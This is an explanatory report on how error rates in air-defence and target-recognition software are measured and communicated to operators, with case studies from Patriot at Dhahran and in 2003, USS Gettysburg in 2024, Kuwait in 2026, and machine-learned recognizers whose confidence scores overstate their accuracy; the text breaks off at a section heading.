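# Error rates in autonomous weapons software and what operators are told about them

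## Targeting errors, failure probabilities and the operator's role

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Some air defence batteries, drones and munitions work this way. Their software detects objects in sensor data, classifies them and marks some as targets, and it makes errors at some rate in each of these tasks. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it. The commander who orders its use may be someone else. An operator needs to know how often the software errs, and in what circumstances, to judge when to rely on it.

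The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treated autonomous weapons as mostly a thing of the future. But Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of US Army air defence, counted the Patriot missile system of 1984 among the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy" in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot is a useful example because, by the definition above, it is an autonomous weapon in only one of its two modes.

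### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual cleared for public release in 1994, describes an engagement from the first radar search to the check that the target has been destroyed. The Army has changed the system since then, and the exact settings were classified even in 1987, but *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, briefly describes much the same sequence. The crew works in a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not shoot at friendly aircraft.

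In the first stage, detection, software steers the radar beam across an assigned sector, and operators see a symbol once the radar has a track. Hills can hide a low-flying aircraft, and if an operator narrows the search, the radar is more likely to detect an aircraft late or miss it. Ground clutter or electronic interference can also produce false tracks. For some jammed tracks, the Army had operators inspect the radar trace themselves and drop the track if they saw a mass of lines, which probably meant clutter.

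The software then follows the object and tries to match it with the tracks of other batteries. Errors in a radar's surveyed position or alignment can make two batteries report one aircraft in two places. A jammer can hide the range, so the operator sees only a direction. Fixing the position reliably requires bearings from at least three batteries.

Classification determines what an object is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes on a radar's signal), while identification determines whose it is. Patriot's 1987 software identified tracks by adding up points. It checked each track's location, speed, jamming emissions and reply to a coded radio challenge against criteria the crew had entered beforehand. Friendly signs added points and hostile signs subtracted them, and the software recalculated the total every few seconds. The operator saw the resulting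 label, such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile". A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder that strayed into a prohibited zone would get no points for a reply and lose points for its position. The software had three sets of point values, for peacetime, raised alert and war, so the same flight path could receive different labels depending on which set was in use.

The weapons status then determines which tracks the software may engage automatically: none under "weapons hold", hostile tracks under "weapons tight", and both hostile and unknown tracks under "weapons free". The software works out which defended site each target threatens, puts the targets in a queue and recalculates the queue every second. However, the list on the operator's screen kept its old order until the operator pressed a switch. A blinking track number warned that the order had changed. The software treats each track's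 label as correct throughout, so if the label is wrong, it can rank and time the engagement perfectly and still cause a wrong shot.

Just before launch, the software sends one more radio challenge, and a valid coded reply cancels the shot. If the interrogation equipment is unavailable, the software skips this check and continues the launch sequence.

After launch, the radar and a ground computer guide the missile close to the target. The missile's receiver then picks up radar energy reflecting off the target, which allows finer corrections. The newer PAC-3 missile has its own seeker, which can find something other than the object on the operator's screen. Hawley believes this happened when a PAC-3 destroyed a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

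An operator can still abort the missile in flight. In the 1987 version, shutting off the radar destroyed any missiles in the air, but the system also lost every track. If the missile flies on and the software cannot establish a kill within a set time, the software records a failure and considers the target for engagement again. A mislabeled aircraft that survives one missile may therefore be fired on again.

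### Consent and veto

Patriot's two engagement modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the targets but an operator must press a switch to engage each one, so a distracted operator lets an enemy through. In automatic mode, the software fires when the target's countdown runs out unless an operator halts it, so the same distraction lets a mistaken launch go ahead.

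Scharre calls operation semi-autonomous, with a human "in the loop", when the machine needs a human's consent to proceed. In supervised autonomous operation, the machine proceeds unless a human "on the loop" stops it. In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot watch or intervene in time. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner learns how it performed only after coming home.

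The value of a veto depends partly on how much time the operator has to use it. Patriot crews set an override time of 0 to 30 seconds, which was the minimum time a target had to stay in the queue before an automatic launch. At zero, the operator had no guaranteed time to intervene. Even at 30 seconds, someone had to notice the track, doubt its label, find a reason for the doubt and act on it before the launch.

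There are good reasons to accept so short a time. Lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, as three to four minutes. According to the slides, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while launching at a friendly aircraft could lead to fewer than ten. On those figures, a weapon that fires by default looks sensible, as long as a fair share of its targets really are missiles.

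In 1987 the U.S. Army called automatic the preferred mode because it expected future conflicts to be intense. Hawley, who worked on studies of the system before it was fielded, recalls that the guidance in 1984 was not to use automatic mode, because the software was too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The guidance may have changed in between. Hawley's larger complaint is that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and that with a badly trained crew such a system is fully automatic in practice, even if official policy requires "positive human control".

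Even when a Patriot operator approved every shot by hand, the operator could still depend on software to judge that the target was hostile. Patriot had separate settings for engagement and identification, and the Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster and more reliable than manual identification.

The same dependence is why this report includes target-nominating software, which is not an autonomous weapon because it proposes targets for a person to approve and does not fire. The person approving those targets is in much the same position as a Patriot operator working down the queue in semi-automatic mode. If that person has no independent view of the target, approval adds little protection against a wrong nomination, and the error rate of the whole process is very nearly that of the software.

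### What the error figures mean

A false alarm occurs when the software declares a target where there is none, or declares a friendly or civilian object hostile. A miss occurs when it fails to declare a real target. The invented counts below show how the usual measures are related. In this example, the software has judged 1,000 tracks, 20 of which are actually hostile.

| | Declared hostile | Not declared hostile | Total |
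|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Really hostile | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Not hostile | 98 (false alarms) | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of observed objects that are targets, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The predictive value is the chance that an object declared hostile really is hostile. Only 18 of the 116 objects declared hostile are hostile, so the predictive value is about 16 percent.

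A manufacturer could truthfully call this software 90 percent accurate, because it judges 900 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, including 90 percent of the hostile ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones. But an operator who fired at every track labeled hostile would be wrong more than five times in six. A program that never labeled anything hostile would be more accurate overall, at 98 percent, but would miss every hostile track. An operator can't interpret "90 percent accurate" without knowing which error it refers to, what the percentage is a percentage of, and where and when it holds.

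The unit used to express an error rate matters as much as the kind of error. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the rate as 18 percent of engagements, or two out of eleven. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, which puts the rate for the same two losses at about 0.005 percent of sorties. The board also estimated that, with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per sighting is smaller still. The rate per engagement is the relevant one when a crew is about to fire, while a pilot planning a flight would want the rate per sortie. None of these rates covers threats that Patriot failed to engage. Patriot did well by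 that measure, since its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights also gives a base rate of roughly 0.02 percent, counting by sortie, which is about a hundredth of the base rate in the table. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but poorly matched the conditions of 2003. In a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same faulty software would have produced a much smaller share of wrong shots.

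A usable failure probability specifies the kind of error, the unit over which it is measured (a track, an engagement or an hour) and the conditions of use, including the weather, terrain, types of target, any jamming and the presence of civilians. An example would be "one friendly aircraft track in 10,000 receives a hostile label, in clear weather and without jamming". In defining risk, Scharre also ties the probability of failure to the conditions of use, describing it as the likelihood that a system departs from its operator's intentions "in a particular environment".

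### What an operator might be told

The simplest error rate to give an operator is the average across all tests. Suppose that target-recognition software on a drone wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles on average, but 0.5 percent in open desert by day and 9 percent in a town at dusk. An operator who knows only the average will expect less than a quarter of the false alarms that occur when the drone is over a town at dusk.

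A rate for present conditions would correct this. Scharre thinks that to control a system effectively, an operator must be able to predict how it will behave in the current environment, including when it will fail, and this rate comes closest to meeting that need. It is harder to supply, because someone must have tested the software in similar conditions and the operator must recognise which conditions apply. It still describes a group of cases, so the operator cannot use it to identify which of the vehicles now on the screen is the false alarm.

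For that, the operator would need a score for this one object. Many recognition programs attach a confidence score to each output, such as 0.9 for "hostile vehicle". The score looks like a probability but may not be one. Score calibration can be tested by checking whether about 90 percent of the outputs with scores near 0.9 are correct. If the software in the table had given 0.9 to each of its 116 hostile declarations, the scores would have been far too high, since only 16 percent of the declarations were correct. Good calibration is not enough either, because a program that gave every one of the 1,000 tracks a 0.02 chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator tell them apart.

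Patriot's 1987 displays showed a countdown beside each target that took account of when an interception would have an acceptable probability of kill. This is the probability that the missile destroys the target, regardless of whether the target is an enemy. To identify the target, operators had a label based on a point total. The U.S. Army attached no probability to this label anywhere in its account of the engagement sequence. Operators could not tell from the label alone whether a track had barely crossed the threshold for "hostile" or far exceeded it. The Army kept its data on system effectiveness in a classified companion manual. It is not publicly known whether those data included the rate of wrong labels or whether console operators ever studied them.

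These kinds of information help only if they change what the operator does. Calibrated trust means relying on the system only as far as its abilities under the current conditions justify. Hawley likewise says Patriot crews must learn through experience when they can trust the system and when it needs closer scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley's nearest term is "automation misuse", an unwarranted reliance on automation that long periods of trouble-free operation tend to encourage. Too little trust is also harmful, because a crew that insists on examining every track in a mass missile attack may run out of time. With the software in the table, an operator who accepts every hostile label fires on 98 harmless objects, and one who rejects them all lets 20 attackers through.

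## Faults in conventional weapon software and what crews knew of them

Patriot's software consisted of rules and formulas that programmers wrote by hand, such as the point totals behind its "hostile" label. Such software does not wear out, and it always produces the same output given the same inputs and internal state. A faulty line of code can therefore sit harmlessly in a weapon for years, then cause an error whenever a particular circumstance arises. The probability of failure depends mainly on how often that circumstance arises in use. An operator who knows the circumstance can often avoid it, or at least watch for it, without knowing the probability of failure.

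### Dhahran, 1991

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, was running but never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

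The computer counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a missile's position, it had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern 0011 repeating forever, just as the threes repeat when one third is written in decimal. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. The errors that GAO lists match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. The converted time therefore fell short by roughly 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.

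The calculated time lagged by 0.0034 seconds after one hour (36,000 ticks) and by about a third of a second after 100 hours (3.6 million ticks).

A third of a second matters because of how Patriot confirmed a target. When the radar first detected something that resembled a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate a region of the sky where the object should appear next. This region is called the range gate. The software then processed only the radar returns from inside the gate. If the object turned up there, the software accepted it as a Scud and could engage it. With the wrong time, the software put the gate in the wrong place, and the error in distance was the missile's speed multiplied by the error in time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

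| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts assume a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 meters per second, which would make the last figure about 575 meters. The outcome is the same at either speed. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

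The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe, operating for a few hours at each site against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles that flew at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in fixed positions for days and faced missiles two and a half times as fast. Both changes made the old rounding error worse.

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders refused to do the same because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. On February 11 the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time, so they thought the Israeli case was atypical. They corrected the calculation anyway and released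 new software on February 16.

On February 21 the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and leave the target off center, and that a software change was coming. It did not specify how long that was. Army officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

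Anyone with the Israeli data could have calculated the shift for longer running times. It grows in proportion to running time, so if it reaches 20 percent after 8 hours, it reaches 50 percent after 20. GAO found that the officials had not used the data for this purpose. A crew that knew the figure could easily have corrected the shift by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Installing the new software meant shutting the battery down for at least an hour or two.

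The new software came too late in any case. GAO reports that it reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape was in Saudi Arabia on February 24 but was not loaded into Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran from elsewhere in the country. GAO does not record whether Alpha Battery's crew had read the February 21 message. Even if they had, it would not have let them tell that they were already 80 hours past the limit.

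An average failure rate would not have helped the crew much, because the fault had almost no effect on a freshly restarted battery but made one that had run for 20 hours almost certain to miss a Scud. The crew also could not have made up for the fault by approving shots by hand, because the software had no track of the Scud for them to engage.

### The two shootdowns of 2003

The Dhahran fault caused a miss, but Patriot's next well-known errors were false alarms, and there were signs of these in 1991. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the Gulf War of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, and the Army ended it with great confidence in the system.

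In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew shot it down. Such a missile threatens the battery itself, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. The error also left them almost no time to question the classification, since they had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army of its efforts to fit Patriot to the people who ran it.

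Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second check before each shot. The software could stay in automatic mode and run the whole engagement sequence, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer supervising engagements at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby status was keeping the launchers from firing. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The director either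 did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

Hawley complains that automatic mode lacked points at which an operator could step in. The standby procedure was an improvised fix in which commanders used the launcher status switch to create such a point. This changed "ready" from a description of the launcher's state to what was in effect the command to fire, and at least one person in the chain of command did not treat it that way.

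Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 differ. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the software had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 Hawley described a false track with no object behind it, and a missile that found the jet with its own seeker. The later account is more detailed, but the part about the seeker is Hawley's belief, not an official finding. The difference would have mattered to an operator, because asking whether the track might be an aircraft would have helped only if the software had mislabeled a real jet. If the track came from interference, the answer would have been no, and the jet would still have been in danger.

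An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because, it found, there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was unjust and reflected hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Patriot did not fire again in that war. The restriction removed the false alarms but meant accepting misses, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing in 2017.

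### What the Army's tests had shown

Two wrong engagements out of eleven are too few to give a precise error rate, but the Army had other evidence from before the war. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how such incidents had become possible. Vane was troubled by what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. It later reviewed about 20 years of test reports.

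Hawley reported that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft and other tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later versions, and information about it did not reach operator training, tactics or the standing procedures of Patriot units. Hawley leaves open whether users "were not informed regarding these problems" or were informed but little effective action followed. The inquiry reports are classified, so it is not publicly known which is closer to the truth, or whether the tests produced a misclassification rate that crews could have been given.

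In either case, crews went to war mistakenly believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley writes that the Army allowed them to go on thinking this. The culture of Patriot units encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and crews who did well in them concluded that they were ready for combat. Accepting a label within seconds was rational if they had never heard that the system's labels could be wrong.

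The engineers and testers who knew of the problem did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that operators would compensate for it. According to Hawley, nobody checked this assumption in testing, and it is hard to see how it could have held. Operators can compensate for a known weakness in classification only if someone has explained which tracks are doubtful and what else to look at, and the people relying on them had not done so.

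Hawley also blames his own profession. The specialists who assessed how soldiers worked with Patriot concentrated on things like controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Hawley says questionnaires are a weak way to find problems with operators' performance, because operators new to a function often "don't know what they don't know". When test results did show such problems, the usual response was to call them training issues for someone to fix later, but mostly no one did.

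The Army made real changes after 2003, the most important of which, in Hawley's view, was accepting that the system is not always right. It added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors taught operators to query the system for evidence for or against its classification of a track. This was a practical way to tell crews about an error without giving them a rate, but querying took time, and the Tornado crew had had less than ten seconds.

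The Army also wrote new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the deficiencies seen in the war. Hawley's team took part in its operational test, after a training period that ran to the summer of 2006. Hawley reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The software dropped tracks or matched them up wrongly, and batteries lost their network connections. It is unclear how much of this was the software's fault, because the soldiers had not met their training objectives, which Hawley thought weakened the results. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. Even so, according to Hawley, the request to release it to units contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly left out the problems with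 operator performance.

A decade later, Hawley wrote that incidents like those in 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. Hawley does not say how many there were, so readers cannot tell whether they had become rarer.

### Crew error, complexity or procurement

The recommended reprimand implies that the F/A-18 shootdown was partly one officer's mistake. That is a weak explanation for Patriot's failures as a whole, because the crews were following their training and the faults existed before the war. It also does little to help prevent another shootdown, since a different officer with the same training and display might well have given the same order.

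Hawley prefers to call the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In some systems, so many parts interact in unexpected ways that failures are inevitable, however careful people are. The loss of the F/A-18 fits this description well. It took interference, a batch of launchers on standby, an ambiguous order and probably a missile seeker that found the wrong object, and none of these alone would have destroyed the jet. Hawley allows that some organizations, such as nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, manage complex and dangerous work with few accidents by staying constantly wary of small errors. Hawley did not think Patriot units met that standard in 2003 or 2017.

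In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the accident partly to how armed forces specify and buy their software years earlier. He argues that a military fixes its requirements at the outset, and developers build to them with little feedback from the people who will use the system. By the time operators discover that a display misleads them or that a rule does not suit their situation, changing the software is slow and expensive. In his account, those earlier decisions contributed to both the crew's mistake and the complexity that overwhelmed them.

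Much in Patriot's history supports Ding. Hawley describes the same sequence from the inside as an "irreversible waterfall", in which the Pentagon writes detailed requirements, then moves through development and testing to field use. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anything Safeguard detected at that altitude was probably a warhead. Patriot worked in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft, where it was much more likely to mislabel what it detected. Copying the logic without thinking through this difference was a specification error that no operator at a console could have undone. The clock at Dhahran is a similar case, because its arithmetic was good enough for the few hours of running that the designers had in mind.

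Other parts of the record fit Ding's account less well. At Dhahran, users' data reached the developers, who released a correction within five days, which is fast for software procurement. They modified the software six times during the conflict. The failures were in the delivery of the tape and the wording of one message. The Army wrote Post-Deployment Build 6 in response to combat experience, yet similar incidents recurred in its test, which also fits the account poorly. Ding could fairly answer that the same procurement system produced both versions.

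These explanations differ on whether anyone could have known about the fault beforehand. If accidents come from interactions that nobody can foresee, no list of known faults will ever be complete, and the most useful thing to tell a crew is to expect surprises. If they come from faults that tests and users have already revealed, the crew can be given the list. The second view is stronger for the misclassification of aircraft, because tests had revealed it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had also warned the Army against relying on automatic mode. According to Hawley, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Perrow's view is more convincing for the exact chain of events behind the loss of the F/A-18. Tests could have revealed the false tracks and the confusion over modes separately without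 showing that they would combine this way.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

A weapon can also misidentify a target because another system fails to send it the right information. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's strike group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The investigators treated the shot as the captain's decision, and in this report's terms the ship's weapons were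 not operating autonomously.

Gettysburg's Aegis combat system had several ways of recognizing a friendly aircraft. Like Patriot, it could send a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). It could also receive the aircraft's own position reports over Link 16, a military data link, and share radar data with other ships and aircraft through a network called Cooperative Engagement Capability. The software then had to match each reply and report to the right radar track. When the matching fails, a track can lack any sign that the jet is friendly even though the radar is following it perfectly.

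Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the ship's consoles, told investigators that the IFF system failed intermittently and in several ways. Sometimes it showed old data, and sometimes it did not match its replies to the tracks from the shared network. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation, reports that Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours on the night of the shootdown. It came back more than two hours before the shots. Observers on Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

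The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, TWZ reported. Others on the ship had seen it fail many times but had not properly passed the information up the chain of command. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 friendly aircraft and 5 missiles approach a ship, and that 99 percent of friendly aircraft answer the radio challenge when the equipment works. On average, half an aircraft and 5 missiles will fail to answer, so a silent track is a missile about nine times in ten. If a fault loses half of the friendly replies, about 25 aircraft and 5 missiles will be silent, and a silent track is a missile only about one time in six. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know about the fault will treat "no reply" as strong evidence of an attack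 when it is weak evidence.

Other things made the situation worse. Gettysburg had limited its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong. Task & Purpose reported that the investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

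The Navy's public statements differ widely on the role of software. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, blames a lack of joint training, crew members' failure to challenge one another forcefully and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention software or faulty equipment. But at a briefing for reporters on the same day, a Navy officer said the IFF problem was one of interoperability and affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, as TWZ reported.

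The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available, and thought the captain had been able to understand and reduce the effects of both the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025. The finding against the captain is more reasonable than the reprimand proposed in 2003, because the equipment on Gettysburg had been visibly failing for weeks and a captain can ask whether it is working. But the finding does not account for a fleet-wide software fault. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions before releasing the report, so outsiders cannot work out how much each cause contributed.

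The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, publishes some information about Aegis, but none that a watchstander could use. *Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in its fiscal year 2025 report, describes tracking exercises in March 2025 on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Gettysburg. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. Testing also continued to raise concerns about software stability in the Aegis display system and the ship's main radar. The office's assessment of one recent version's combat effectiveness is classified, and the office says it does not have enough data to judge the wider series of versions. The entry does not discuss the shootdown, and the problems on Chosin may not be the ones that affected Gettysburg.

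### Kuwait, 2026

The most serious recent case, and the least understood, occurred on March 2, 2026, local time, when three US Air Force F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the same day that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), gave no reason for the mistake.

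Press reports soon suggested that the "air defenses" were a fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter, while Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft during its investigation. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed an account, based on three people who knew of the initial reports, that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ said it could not confirm this account. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, counted the three jets as losses to friendly fire. This establishes the kind of loss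 but does not explain why it happened.

No official findings on the cause appear to be public as of early December 2026, so software's role is still unknown. The Kuwaiti pilot may have misidentified the jets by eye or on radar. A ground controller may have passed on a wrong identification, or the American jets' coded replies may not have reached the Kuwaiti systems. Each cause would call for a different warning to crews.

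American forces had another such loss on December 4, 2026, when an Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary assessment, which attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That phrase could cover a pilot's misjudgment, a false track or a friendly identification reply that never arrived.

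## Errors in machine-learned target recognition

Programmers wrote Patriot's rules for what counted as hostile, so an engineer could trace a wrong label back to a particular rule. For most newer target-recognition software, developers collect correctly labeled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside a program until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what the program should treat as evidence of a tank, and when it gets one wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described such an error in April 2026 as the algorithm "functioning exactly as designed, on inputs it was not designed for".

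### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers for brightness and color. The recognizer multiplies these numbers by weights set in training, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Early layers respond to edges and texture, and later ones to larger shapes such as wheels or a gun barrel. The last layer produces a raw score for each label on a fixed list. Radar data can go through the same process once software has arranged the strength of the returns into a grid by distance and direction.

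A common formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into figures that look like probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. If a vehicle gets raw scores of 4.0 for "tank", 1.4 for "truck" and 0.7 for "car", the powers are about 54.6, 4.1 and 2.0, which add up to 60.7. The confidence score for "tank" is 54.6 divided by 60.7, or 0.90. The operator sees a box marked "tank 0.90" around the vehicle if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

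Softmax scores always add up to 1, whatever is in the picture. If the only labels are tank, truck and car, the software must label a combine harvester as one of the three, and it may well give "tank" a score of 0.90. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, warn that such software still gives "baseless" guidance when no known pattern fits a scene. Some recognizers score each label separately or include a "none of these" label, which helps most when the training images included things like harvesters.

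Training also tends to push scores too high. The usual penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, which is about 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.010 for 0.99. Training can therefore keep reducing the penalty by raising scores on images the recognizer already labels correctly. After enough repetition, nearly all the training images score close to 1. New images often score almost as high, although the recognizer is wrong about more of them.

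### Why an error rate belongs to its test data

Developers measure the error rate on labeled images that they kept out of training, so the result is an average over those images. A recognizer might identify 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 60 percent of those partly hidden by trees. If 90 percent of the vehicles in the test images are in the open, it will identify 91.5 percent overall. On a front where 70 percent are partly hidden, the same program will identify 70.5 percent, even though its accuracy in each condition is unchanged.

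In practice, accuracy on each type of scene often falls too. Jatho and Kroll cite research in which recognizers did worse on a second set of images from the same source as the first, while human viewers did not. They were responding to General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernization command, who had said in 2021 that he could not imagine software failing to beat a gunner who had to identify 90 percent of vehicles on flash cards. They accept that software might do better than gunners on flash cards but deny that this predicts how it will do on a battlefield.

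Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. An experimental target recognition program had done well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

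The 25 percent figure comes from an official's recollection of one test. The official, Simpson, did not say how many images were used, or whether the figure was the share of missiles found or the share of labels that were correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's unclear which caused the poor result. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test. Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm. That may be fair to the programmers, but an operator would have seen the same misleading score either way.

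### How a score of 0.9 can mean 25 percent

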